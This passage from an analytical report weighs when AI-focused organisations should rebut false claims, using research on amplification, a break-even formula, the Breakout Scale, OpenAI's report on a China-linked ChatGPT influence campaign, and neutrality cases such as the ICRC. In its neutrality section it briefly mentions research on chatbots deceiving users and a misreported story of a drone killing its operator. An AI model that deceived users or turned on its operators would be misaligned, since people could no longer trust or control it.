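The most obvious danger is that a rebuttal reaches people who had not heard the claim. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) gives the example of a Russian-run Twitter account that posted an anti-Muslim message after a terrorist attack in London in March 2017. Some of Britain's biggest tabloids featured the message. Much of the coverage was hostile, but it introduced the account to a large new audience.

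A rebuttal also signals that a claim matters, because people assume that if someone bothers to deny a claim, others must believe it. In 2010 a Florida pastor, Terry Jones, threatened to burn the Koran. Large news organisations mostly ignored him at first, but bloggers did not. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, eventually complained that a pastor with a church of no more than fifty people could get the world's attention, and the media reported her complaint too. The researcher danah boyd tells this story in a talk to journalists (boyd (2018), *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism*). When Jones burned a Koran in March 2011, at least 12 people died in violent protests in Afghanistan.

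Journalists may ignore a lone false post but report a dispute about it. For *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), Phillips interviewed 50 people with close knowledge of the news media. They described pressure to cover whatever other outlets were covering and a habit of giving both sides of a story, even when one side was false. When the head of the World Health Organization answered Elon Musk's claim about sovereignty in 2023, he gave reporters a dispute between two famous men to write about. Such a story may give the claim and the correction equal space.

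Finally, third parties can quote only the part of a rebuttal that suits them, and their audience may never see the original. A think tank quoted an OpenAI report this way in June 2026.

Search engines can make the problem worse. Conspiracy theorists had long called witnesses to mass shootings "crisis actors", and boyd reports that searches for the phrase spiked once news organisations began to deny it. The people most likely to look it up were those who distrusted the press, and they found pages that the conspiracy theorists had prepared. A phrase with few reliable pages about it is called a data void. The spike shows that the denials made people curious, but not how many came to believe the theory. An organisation can reduce the risk by answering the substance of a claim without repeating its slogan.

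### The case for strategic silence

Journalists debated this problem intensely after the 2016 American election. Far-right groups had wanted press attention and got plenty of it, even from reporters who despised them. Phillips proposed that editors ask three questions before covering such material, namely whether the story has spread beyond the community it came from, whether coverage would do some social good, and whether it could cause harm, for example by inspiring imitators.

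In June 2018 boyd and her colleague Joan Donovan went further in a *Guardian* opinion article, *The case for quarantining extremist ideas*. They asked editors to consider "strategic silence" towards white supremacists, and pointed out that the Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s had regarded press coverage as its best recruiting tool. Journalists were outraged because they took this as a demand that they keep quiet. In *Stop the Presses?*, Donovan and boyd later argued for "strategic amplification" instead. Editors already choose what to publicise, and on this view they should weigh the effects of that choice, as many do when they report a suicide.

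In *5 Lessons for Reporting in an Age of Disinformation*, First Draft, a non-profit that trained journalists to deal with false information, describes a "tipping point" for deciding when to report a false claim. Journalists who report the claim before that point publicise something that might have faded away, and those who wait too long find that it has taken hold. First Draft's ethics editor wrote in a guide for newsrooms, *Responsible Reporting in an Age of Information Disorder* (Kwan, 2019), that a claim generally reaches the tipping point when it leaves a niche community and crosses to another platform, or starts to spread very fast on one platform.

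Kwan's *Responsible reporting on disinformation* describes how First Draft decided when to report on a hoax during the 2019 British election. On 2 November, its staff noticed a tweet with a forged newspaper article accusing Jo Swinson, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, of shooting squirrels with a slingshot. Users had already shared the tweet almost 1,000 times. Three days later, somebody posted a longer version on the blogging site Medium under the name of an invented local paper, and by mid-month pro-Brexit Facebook groups had shared that version nearly 4,000 times. Although the hoax had crossed platforms twice, First Draft held back because mostly partisan groups were sharing it. It published only after a radio station asked Swinson about the squirrels on 19 November.

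This case doesn't show whether silence helped, because the hoax reached national radio anyway and might have got there sooner if First Draft had spoken. The rest of the evidence for strategic silence is also mostly cases and interviews. It shows that manipulators want coverage, even hostile coverage. In 2017, for example, users of the message board 4chan celebrated when news organisations fact-checked their rumours about Emmanuel Macron's finances. But manipulators may be wrong about whether coverage helps them.

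Silence also works only if others keep silent too. Phillips warned in 2018 that a less careful reporter might cover the story first. In *Weirder Oxygen and Weirder Amplification*, Phillips (2024) wrote that the press had lost much of its power to decide what the public hears, because millions of people get their information from platforms such as TikTok. The Center for Journalism Ethics (2024) still advises reporters that most disinformation does not deserve professional coverage and that they should wait for the tipping point.

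### Do corrections mislead new audiences?

The case for silence assumes that people who first hear a claim through a correction will believe it more than if they had never heard it. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick tested this in three experiments with a total of 1,718 Americans, reported in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*

The researchers chose 12 little-known claims, six true (such as that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn) and six false. In the first experiment, some participants saw only fact-checks, which repeated each claim and marked it "TRUE" or "FALSE" without explanation. Others saw only the claims, or the claims followed by the fact-checks, and a control group saw nothing. A week later, everyone answered questions that tested indirectly whether they were reasoning as if the claims were true. The researchers used bare labels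 and a delay because both should make people remember the claim and forget the correction.

People who had seen only the fact-checks scored 5.40 for the false claims on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.06 for the control group, a small but statistically significant backfire. But when participants directly rated how much they believed the false claims, the two groups were almost identical, at 4.39 and 4.38.

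The second experiment had more than twice as many participants, and the backfire disappeared. The scores after a week were 4.99 with the fact-checks and 5.01 without. In the third, some participants memorised a complicated pattern of dots while they read each fact-check, which should have weakened their memory of the correction further. They scored 5.08, against 5.11 for the control group. Participants who memorised only a trivial pattern scored 4.74, so the fact-checks had reduced their reliance on the false claims. Across the three experiments, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick calculated that the main results were about nine times more likely if there was no backfire than if there was one.

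This is good evidence against the idea that a correction misleads the people who read it, but it does not rule out the other dangers. The claims were trivia that nobody had a political reason to believe, and the fact-checks came from a fictional group that participants had been told was independent. Nobody could look up the claims or hear a politician repeat them. In the second experiment, people who saw only the false claims believed them more after a week, with an average rating of 5.06 against 4.29 in the control group. So a rebuttal can still create new believers if it leads other people to repeat the claim without the correction.

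Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick also warned about framing. An official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax" may convince everybody that there are none, but people who dislike taxes may start to see climate policy as a threat. Similarly, the headline "AI bill will not send developers to prison" might correct the false belief and still make people associate the bill with prison.

### A break-even rule

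A little algebra shows how common a claim must be before a rebuttal does more good than harm. Let s be the share of the rebuttal's audience that has already heard the claim, c the average fall in belief among those people, and r the average rise among everyone else. If belief means the share of people who think the claim is true, c = 0.15 means that 15 in every 100 people who had already heard the claim stop believing it.

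In an audience of N people, the rebuttal removes N × s × c believers and creates N × (1 − s) × r. It helps when

s × c > (1 − s) × r.

Adding s × r to both sides gives s × (c + r) > r, and therefore

s > r/(c + r).

If c is 0.15 and r is 0.01, the threshold is 0.01/0.16, or 6.25%. For a rebuttal that will reach 500,000 people, at least 31,250 of them should already have heard the claim. The table shows a case on each side of the threshold. All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured c or r for a claim about AI risk.

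| | 2,000 have heard the claim | 200,000 have heard the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Share already exposed (s) | 0.4% | 40% |
| People who stop believing it | 300 | 30,000 |
| People who start believing it | 4,980 | 3,000 |
| Net result | 4,680 more believers | 27,000 fewer believers |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of r to c. If the correction fades until c is only 0.03 on the day of a vote, and r stays at 0.01, the threshold rises to 25%. The experiments on new audiences give an even wider range of thresholds. They used a scale from 0 to 10, but the rule works on any scale that c and r share. In the first experiment, the fact-checks lowered the score by 0.27 among people who had seen the false claims, a difference that was not statistically significant, and raised it by 0.34 among people who had not. The threshold would be about 56%. In the second experiment, r was slightly below zero,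 so a rebuttal would help however few people had heard the claim.

The rise among new audiences, r, is the hardest of the three to measure because it is probably tiny. Suppose 10% of people would believe a claim on first hearing it, and a rebuttal raises this to 11%. An experiment would need about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The share already exposed, s, is also hard to measure because platforms count views, not people. The organisation could at least survey its own readers, though they may be unusual. Researchers know most about c.

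The rule leaves out three things that an organisation should add by judgement:

- Some people who have not heard the claim will hear it soon anyway. If a campaign has booked television advertising for next week, the organisation should count its likely viewers as already exposed.
- Third parties may carry the claim to people who never see the rebuttal. Suppose that 5% of those people come to believe it. In the second case in the table, the gain of 27,000 would be gone once the claim had reached 540,000 of them.
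- The rule counts everyone equally, whether or not they have any influence on the decision. A claim that few members of the public have heard may have reached every office in a legislature. The organisation may then do better to write to those offices privately.

### Estimating exposure with the Breakout Scale

Without a survey, an organisation can get a rough idea of exposure from where a claim has travelled. Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale for this purpose. He was then director of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses social media, according to Brookings, which published the scale. He reasoned that outsiders cannot measure how an influence operation changes beliefs while it is still running, but can see which communities its message has reached. Breakout is the point at which the message travels beyond the accounts and communities that started it. The scale has six categories:

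1. The campaign stays on one platform and does not break out. In 2017 a network of Polish accounts produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, accusing political protesters of being a paid crowd, and fell silent within a couple of hours.
2. The campaign breaks out but stays on one platform, or it uses several platforms without breaking out on any. A pro-Chinese network called Spamouflage Dragon ran hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but all the reactions came from its own members.
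3. The campaign breaks out on several platforms, but the mainstream media have not reported it. The conspiracy theory QAnon was at this stage before newspapers noticed it.
4. Mainstream media carry the message. In January 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* included tweets from two Russian-run accounts in an article about Starbucks's offer of jobs to refugees.
5. A celebrity or politician repeats the message. In September 2016 Donald Trump said that Google was suppressing bad news about Hillary Clinton, a theory that fact-checkers had debunked in June and a Russian outlet had recently revived.
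6. The campaign causes a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence. In 2016 the chairwoman of the Democratic National Committee resigned after the release of emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen.

In the first two categories, s is probably close to zero for a general audience, and the break-even rule favours silence unless r is zero too. By the fourth or fifth, s will often be above a threshold of a few per cent. The third category is harder to judge. Nimmo thinks a timely exposure or some other response is crucial at that stage, because it is the last chance to act before the story leaves social media. First Draft waited longer with the squirrel hoax and published only once it had reached national radio. Nimmo's advice makes sense for an organisation that expects the story to reach the press anyway, and waiting makes sense for one that thinks it may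 still die out.

An organisation should compare the audience a claim has already reached with its own readership. A rumour confined to one forum for AI researchers is in the first category, but half the subscribers to a newsletter for AI researchers might have seen it. Hostile coverage also counts as breakout. If a national newspaper reports the organisation's rebuttal of an obscure campaign, the rebuttal may have moved the campaign from the first category to the fourth.

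The sixth category is an exception, because a campaign can reach it with a tiny audience. In May 2016 Russian operators organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited people attending one of them to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still thinks that anyone who had discovered the plan in advance should have treated it as urgent.

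According to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, the scale suits operations that need to go viral but has limits when an operation can succeed without wide exposure. For example, a false briefing for one head of government would hardly register on the scale before the government acted.

### The Data Center Bandwagon campaign

In 2026 OpenAI publicised an influence operation that almost nobody had noticed. It concerned data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need. Americans were already arguing about whether to build them near people's homes. A Gallup survey in May found that 71% opposed construction in their communities, although a Harvard/MIT poll put local opposition at only 32%. Some people who wanted to build data centres blamed China for the opposition.

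In May, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes cryptocurrency, published a report alleging that foreign money, some of it from the Chinese Communist Party, was behind popular campaigns against data centres. The report's author, Sam Lyman, told WIRED (*China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*) that he became interested after Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion of AI safety in April with four experts, two of them from China. He called the event ["such an obvious psyop"]. Kevin O'Leary, an investor planning a huge data centre in Utah, used a graphic from the report in a video. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said that places trying to build data centres were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda. In early June, House Republicans cited the report in a letter asking the administration to investigate.

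Shortly before OpenAI published, industry groups also said, in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, that China and its proxies were driving a barrage of posts, but admitted they could not say how many. None of the examples Axios listed came from China. They included an account in Africa that repeated a story based on reporting in *The New York Times*, and a Facebook page called "Indiana Life" run from Bangladesh. One of the groups asked the chairs of the congressional intelligence committees to investigate.

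On 10 June OpenAI released *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). It had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China, and it named their activity the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. The users wrote prompts in Chinese asking for short English comments, written as if by Americans of various backgrounds. They also asked for comic strips about rising electricity prices, based on a regional newspaper's reporting. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the results beside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thought the users worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad.

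OpenAI "found no evidence of meaningful breakout" by the campaign about data centres. It put a second campaign, about tariffs and technology, in Category One of Nimmo's scale. CyberScoop's article *‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT* reported ratings of 1 and 2 for the two campaigns, so the data-centre campaign must be the one in Category Two. The tariff campaign had links to a network of accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen.

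OpenAI gave two main reasons for publicising the failed campaign. It wanted to help companies, governments and the public recognise and disrupt similar operations, and it thought the campaign showed which messages Chinese operators were testing against American AI. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, an official told reporters that OpenAI had apparently never before seen a China-linked operation use its models to interfere in the data centre debate.

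OpenAI also had an interest in the subject, because it was trying to build more data centres. Nimmo now works there as a principal investigator, and CyberScoop named him as the report's author. So he was using a scale he had invented to rate a campaign against his own employer's industry. That makes the low ratings more believable, because higher ones would have better suited OpenAI's case for data centres. But outsiders cannot check the evidence from users' prompts, and OpenAI chose which operations to publicise. Nimmo told reporters that the operation had not created the debate and that he had seen no sign of success.

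Others were less careful with OpenAI's report. On 15 June, *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, used it to argue for sanctions and possibly tighter export controls. OpenAI had written that the campaign was significant "not because the operation appears to have shifted public opinion" but because Chinese operators were testing messages. The think tank quoted the part about testing, left out the part about public opinion, and wrote that "Beijing" was doing the testing. It did not mention that the campaign had failed to spread widely. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called the report a "considerable boon" to Republicans who blamed foreigners for opposition to data centers.

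It is harder to show that the report changed what politicians did. On the day OpenAI published it, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence, but House Republicans had sent their letter the week before. The report gave them better evidence for part of a claim they were already making.

Researchers objected to the larger claim that China was behind the opposition. Graphika had followed the debate on several platforms for a year, and its analyst Dina Sadek told WIRED that "domestic US actors are leading the online anti-data center conversation". She had found no organised foreign campaign, apart from some Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that might exist only to make money, and a network of AI-generated personas that occasionally mentioned American technology companies. Ben Green of the University of Michigan also called the opposition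 real and organic (Hindi, 2026, *Data center backlash is real*).

The break-even rule gives different results for the two claims in this affair. The first is the campaign's own message, that data centres raise household electricity bills. Millions of Americans had heard it from ordinary news reports, and OpenAI did not say it was false, so there was nothing to rebut. It was reasonable to expose the accounts that were posing as Americans and repeating it, but hardly anybody had seen their posts, and OpenAI could have reported the accounts to the platforms privately. A public report did let outsiders see how people were misusing ChatGPT, which is a good reason for a company to publish even a Category Two case. The report's title would have been harder to misuse if it had mentioned that the campaign failed.

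The second claim is that China is driving the opposition to data centres. Nimmo designed his scale to cover any message, including a sincere one. By early June this claim had reached at least the fifth category, because a cabinet secretary had repeated much of it on television. An organisation with Graphika's evidence had little reason to fear that a rebuttal would spread the claim further.

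## What neutrality rules out, and what losing it costs

Even an organisation that was not worried about spreading the claim about China and data centres might have kept quiet, because correcting a member of President Trump's cabinet can look like siding with the Democrats. Whether a correction breaks neutrality depends on what the organisation has promised to be neutral about.

### Parties, policies and procedure

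People use the word "neutral" for at least three promises:

- Partisan neutrality means favouring no party or candidate. A factual rebuttal keeps this promise even when a politician made the false claim, as long as the organisation would correct the other party for the same mistake and does not tell anyone how to vote.
- Policy neutrality means not recommending for or against a particular law, treaty or measure. A rebuttal keeps this promise if it stops at the fact. "SB 1047 does not jail developers for failing to foresee misuse" is neutral on policy. Adding "so the governor should sign it" is not.
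- Even-handed procedure means choosing and checking claims by the same rules, whoever made them and whoever gains. A single rebuttal cannot show whether an organisation does this, but its record can. Ten corrections of people who dismiss AI risk and none of people who exaggerate it would look bad, unless the second group had made no comparable false claims.

A group that lobbies both parties for the same AI bill can keep a promise of partisan neutrality, but not one of policy neutrality.

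An organisation can be even-handed and still be accused of bias. In *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) counted how often fact-checkers had examined each member of Congress between 2018 and 2021. The fact-checkers had not examined Republicans more often than Democrats, although critics frequently accuse them of bias against Republicans.

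### What neutral institutions have promised

The Red Cross has the strictest neutrality rule. According to the ICRC's *Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross*, the movement may not take sides in hostilities or engage in "controversies of a political, racial, religious or ideological" nature. Read literally, this forbids even an accurate contribution to a political argument, so an AI organisation with the same rule could not have corrected Y Combinator's jail claim.

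The Red Cross adopted neutrality so that it could "enjoy the confidence of all". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works in war zones, explains in *Russia–Ukraine international armed conflict* that neutrality "isn't a value as much as it is an operational necessity". Its staff need both armies to let them across the front line. An evaluator that tests rival companies' models needs similar access, but a think tank that works from public documents does not.

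Universities have a different reason for restraint. In 1967 a committee chaired by the law professor Harry Kalven wrote the University of Chicago's *Kalven Report*, which set a "heavy presumption" against the university expressing opinions on the political and social issues of the day. The committee argued that a university cannot adopt such an opinion without censuring the members who disagree. It left those members free to speak for themselves and called the university "the home and sponsor of critics".

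That reasoning is strong for a disputed claim, such as a forecast about human extinction, because scholars who have studied the evidence disagree. It is weak for a claim about who sponsored a bill, because no minority of scholars has a considered objection to the list of sponsors. The committee also made an exception, saying that the university has an obligation to defend itself when part of society threatens its mission of free inquiry.

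The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a narrower rule. Its reports should be neutral on policy, though they may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. This rules out recommendations but allows corrections. In December 2009, after somebody published stolen emails from climate scientists, one of the IPCC's working groups publicly stood by its findings. A month later the IPCC had to admit that a passage saying Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035 was poorly substantiated. The error probably harmed the IPCC's reputation more than the rebuttal did.

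The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's scientific panel on AI both follow the IPCC's model. The report summarises evidence without recommending particular policies, and the panel has to be "non-prescriptive". The panel's mandate also covers only non-military AI, a limit the IPCC doesn't have. It could point out that a politician had misreported research on how often chatbots deceive their users, but correcting the story about an Air Force drone killing its operator would be outside its remit, however obvious the mistake.

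### What charity law forbids and leaves free

Most American research charities are 501(c)(3) organisations, named after the section of the tax code that exempts them from income tax. The law forbids them to take part in any campaign for or against a candidate for public office, including by publishing statements. It also forbids them to make lobbying a substantial part of their work.

Many charities can choose a fixed spending limit on lobbying instead of that vague standard. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its exempt purposes in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with lobbying capped at $1 million in total. A charity that spends $2 million may therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000). It may spend no more than a quarter of that, $62,500, on urging the public to contact legislators.

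Few rebuttals would count against this allowance. A message to a legislator is lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it, and a message to the public usually must also urge action. A charity's report can even take a view on a bill without counting as lobbying if it is "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". To qualify, it must give the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion, must not directly urge them to act, and must not go only to people on one side. The law therefore allows much more than policy neutrality does.

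Charities need to take more care around elections. The tax authorities consider, among other things, whether a statement names a candidate, how close it comes to an election, whether the issue divides the candidates, and whether its timing is tied to another event, such as a vote in the legislature. A charity that corrects a senator's claim about an AI bill in the week of a committee vote is fairly safe, but it would be taking a real risk if it ran the same correction as an advertisement just before the senator stood for re-election.

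In England and Wales a charity cannot exist to change the law. It may campaign for a change in law or policy to serve its charitable purpose, as long as campaigning does not become its only continuing activity. It may not support a party or candidate. The Charity Commission allows emotive material but expects it to be factually accurate, so a charity that exaggerates the danger of AI could have a problem with its regulator as well as with its critics. In the year before a general election, organisations must also register with the Electoral Commission if they spend more than £10,000 on activities that people could reasonably regard as intended to influence votes. A costly campaign against one party's claims about AI might count, even if it never mentioned voting.

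In both places, an accurate correction that recommends no vote and no policy is usually lawful. An organisation that gives the law as its reason for silence may really be worried about its donors or its access to officials.

### The argument for silence

The case for staying silent to protect neutrality has three premises:

1. The organisation is useful because all sides trust it.
2. If it rebuts one side's campaign, that side will trust it less.
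3. This loss will do more harm than the correction does good.

If all three hold, the organisation should stay silent.

The first premise is true of the ICRC and partly true of AI evaluators, but many scientific bodies don't have the trust of all sides to begin with. *Rebuilding GeoHealth* cites a Pew survey from January 2026 in which 89% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans had confidence that scientists act in the public interest. A body that lacks one side's trust can't lose it by speaking out, though silence might help to win it. The public also doesn't generally want scientists to keep out of politics. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, majorities in most countries wanted scientists to engage more in policymaking.

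Most of the research bears on the second premise, and people who argue for silence often start with an experiment on a political endorsement.

### Endorsements and advocacy

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang told a random half of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement, while the others read about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023).

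Among Trump's supporters, news of *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden lowered trust that the journal was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. These are large effects, and the news also changed what people did. When Zhang offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19, 37.1% of the Trump supporters in the control group asked for *Nature*'s. Among those who had read about the endorsement, the figure was 14.2 percentage points lower, a fall of 38%. The news raised Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* only slightly, and there was little evidence that it improved anyone's opinion of Biden.

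Trust in American scientists as a whole fell too, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) confirmed the damage to *Nature* but found weaker evidence of wider damage. Zhang measured trust only once, straight after people read the message, so the study doesn't show how long the loss lasts.

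Recommending a policy seems to damage credibility much less than recommending a candidate. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues showed Americans a biography and a Facebook post of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson. The study had 1,235 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Depending on the version, Wilson described new evidence, urged action in general or backed a particular policy. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and not when he called for lower emissions from coal-fired ones. The researchers had not tested openly partisan statements, as one of them explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned, in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy*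 (2017), that scientists should not take them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

Newer studies more consistently find that losing neutrality reduces credibility. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose political views showed in their tweets. People rated strongly Republican academics 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic academics 11% less credible. For moderate Republicans and Democrats, the drops were 9% and 7%. The results held up in a second sample of 2,000 people.

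*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects. Its 491 participants thought a scientist who attended rallies was slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who gave public lectures, but no less persuasive. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which climate scientists gained credibility by writing opinion articles in favour of education campaigns. The gain disappeared when the scientists recommended regulation, which lends some support to policy neutrality.

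These studies are weak evidence about factual corrections. *Nature* told people whom to vote for, and no document can prove such advice right, whereas readers can check a claim that a bill contains no jail clause by reading the bill. Zhang left open whether *Nature* would have lost as much trust if it had made the same criticisms of the Trump administration without endorsing anyone. He also found that the damage was two to three times greater among Trump supporters who had been sure that *Nature* would not endorse anybody than among those who had been sure that it had. People who expect an organisation to publish corrections should be less surprised by one.

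Readers may guess an organisation's politics from the claims it chooses to correct. In a further test, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg found that Republicans gave less credit to economists who merely shared research with politically unwelcome implications, even when the economists gave no sign of their own politics. Rebutting one side's campaign is more like sharing such research than like making a political endorsement.

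### How corrections affect trust in the corrector

A few experiments have measured this directly. In autumn 2016, Emily Vraga and Leticia Bode showed students an imitation Twitter feed with a news story that wrongly blamed genetically modified mosquitoes for the Zika outbreak. In some versions, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, replied that this was false. The reply reduced belief in the claim. It did not harm the CDC's credibility, even among students who had believed the story (Vraga 2017, *Expert organizations can be effective in correcting health misinformation on social media*). But most of the public respected the CDC at the time, and few people had a political reason to defend the mosquito theory.

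Randy Stein and Caroline Meyersohn report a less encouraging result in Nieman Lab's *Readers are more suspicious of journalists providing corrections than journalists providing confirmations* (2024). They gave people fact-checks of claims about politics and economics. About 22% strongly distrusted a journalist who had debunked a claim, compared with about 10% for a journalist who had confirmed one. People were also warier of articles that exposed a false advertising claim, so party loyalty cannot be the whole explanation. However, they compared corrections with confirmations, and an organisation needs to know how corrections compare with silence.

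The best political test comes from Argentina's 2021 midterm elections. In *The fact-checking dilemma*, Aruguete, Calvo and Ventura (2025) showed 5,757 people real tweets about COVID-19 case numbers, then verdicts from the fact-checking organisation Chequeado. People rated Chequeado's quality more highly after reading a verdict, even one that went against their own side. Unwelcome verdicts did not significantly change where people placed Chequeado politically, while welcome ones made it seem closer to their own views. *The sustainability of fact checking in polarized times*, an earlier paper on the same panel, had reported that people saw the fact-checker as biased after it corrected them. The newer analysis followed a plan registered in advance, so it probably deserves more weight, but the disagreement is a reason for caution.

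A correction can change people's beliefs even when they think its source is biased. *Perceiving as biased but nevertheless persuaded?* found that fact-checks by partisan media in South Korea and the United States made those media look more biased but still corrected beliefs. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), a small experiment with 216 people, also found that openly partisan fact-checkers could correct false beliefs.

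A reputation for bias makes corrections less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in LLMs reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with an AI model. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced the correction's effect by 23% to 28%, apparently because people argued back more. Opponents can therefore weaken a correction with little effort by calling its author partisan before anyone has read it.

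So the second premise is probably true in many cases, but an organisation that publishes an accurate, checkable correction will probably lose much less trust than *Nature* did. How much less is uncertain, because none of these experiments tested an AI organisation that rebutted one side's campaign.

### When the loss exceeds the gain

The third premise is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a rebuttal raises the chance of a sound decision by c. It also lowers, by d, the chance that the organisation's advice will lead to a sound decision on each of n later occasions. If the present decision is w times as important as each of the later ones, the rebuttal is worthwhile when

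w × c > n × d.

Let c be 0.05, d be 0.01 and n be 10. If all the decisions are equally important, the gain is 0.05 and the loss is 0.10, so the organisation should keep quiet. If the present decision is four times as important as the others, perhaps because nobody can reverse it, the gain is 0.20 and the organisation should speak. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured d for an AI organisation.

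The rule helps explain why institutions behave so differently. The value of n is large for a UN panel that hopes to advise governments for decades, and close to zero for a coalition that will dissolve after one vote. The rule also shows that the third premise does not always hold, because whether it holds depends on how much each decision matters.

### Silence can mislead too

Silence can also lose an organisation trust, which the argument so far has left out. The ICRC, which has more experience of staying silent than most organisations, says on its page about Ukraine that people look for explicit support for their own side, and that a lack of support is "easy to mistake for support of the opposing side". If silence lowers the chance of success on each later occasion by e, the net loss from speaking is only n × (d − e). With e at 0.006 in the first example above, that loss falls from 0.10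 to 0.04, and the rebuttal becomes worthwhile.

Most people will not notice the silence of an organisation they have barely heard of. They are more likely to notice if it regularly corrects false claims about AI and then says nothing about a famous one.

Some organisations try to avoid the choice by reporting both sides. This informs people well when experts are divided, as they are about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but it creates a false balance when one side is wrong. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming that leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. In about 53% of them, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it, long after most climate scientists had accepted the human contribution.

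Such balance can mislead even readers who have the right figures. The psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with a statement. Some of them also read a comment from one economist on each side. When nearly all the panel agreed, people who read the comments thought the experts were more divided than people who saw only the figures did. A neutral report on SB 1047 that included the line "some say developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, while others disagree" could have had the same effect.

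### The Red Cross in Ukraine and Gaza

In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, people accused the ICRC of helping to move Ukrainians to Russia by force. On 26 March it published a news release, *Ukraine*, saying it never helps organise forced evacuations. It had helped with two evacuations, on 15 and 18 March, both from Sumy to Lubny, another Ukrainian city. It also confirmed one true part of the story, that it was discussing opening an office in Rostov, in southern Russia. The ICRC said it had to answer because the misinformation was putting its staff at risk and could lose it access to people in need.

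When the ICRC denied helping to forcibly evacuate Ukrainians to Russia, it did not name its accusers. Citizen Digital's *ICRC denies aiding forced evacuations of Ukrainians to Russia* suggested that it was replying to Roman Rukomeda, a Ukrainian political analyst. In another statement the ICRC complained of "deliberate, targeted attacks", and Swissinfo's *what can the Red Cross do and not do in Ukraine?* noted that it did not say who was behind them. Leaving out the names avoided a quarrel with either government, but it also meant that readers could not check the allegation of a deliberate campaign.

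The denial did not end the criticism. The next day, the chairman of the Ukrainian parliament's health committee, Mykhailo Radutskyi, urged the ICRC to drop its plans for Rostov and not to support the "abduction of Ukrainians". According to Swissinfo, the ICRC told Reuters that it had no first-hand information about forced evacuations to Russia. Many Ukrainians wanted the ICRC to condemn Russia, so denying its own involvement could not satisfy them. Their anger had a real cause, and a year later the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin over the unlawful deportation of Ukrainian children.

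In Gaza the ICRC faced accusations from both sides. In December 2023 it published a page of corrections, *Debunking harmful narratives about our work*, denying that its staff were spies and defending its preference for private talks, and in January 2025 it issued another statement. *Facing flak, Red Cross defends its role in Israel-Hamas war* (Pedrero, 2025) reported that some critics were accusing the ICRC of doing too little for Israeli hostages and others of doing too little for Palestinian detainees. The ICRC also made its case to American conservatives in the Washington Examiner's *Hostages, humanity, and hard choices*, where it objected to how Hamas had staged the release of hostages.

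In both wars the ICRC corrected claims about its own conduct, which it could document, and left most of the fighting parties' other claims unanswered. An AI evaluator could likewise answer a false claim that its tests were rigged without joining the debate over whether companies should have to be tested.

### The OPCW and Douma

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty that bans chemical weapons. On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a Syrian town that government forces were besieging. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine. The mission did not say who, because it had no mandate to identify the attacker. Russia and Syria maintained that rebels had staged the attack.

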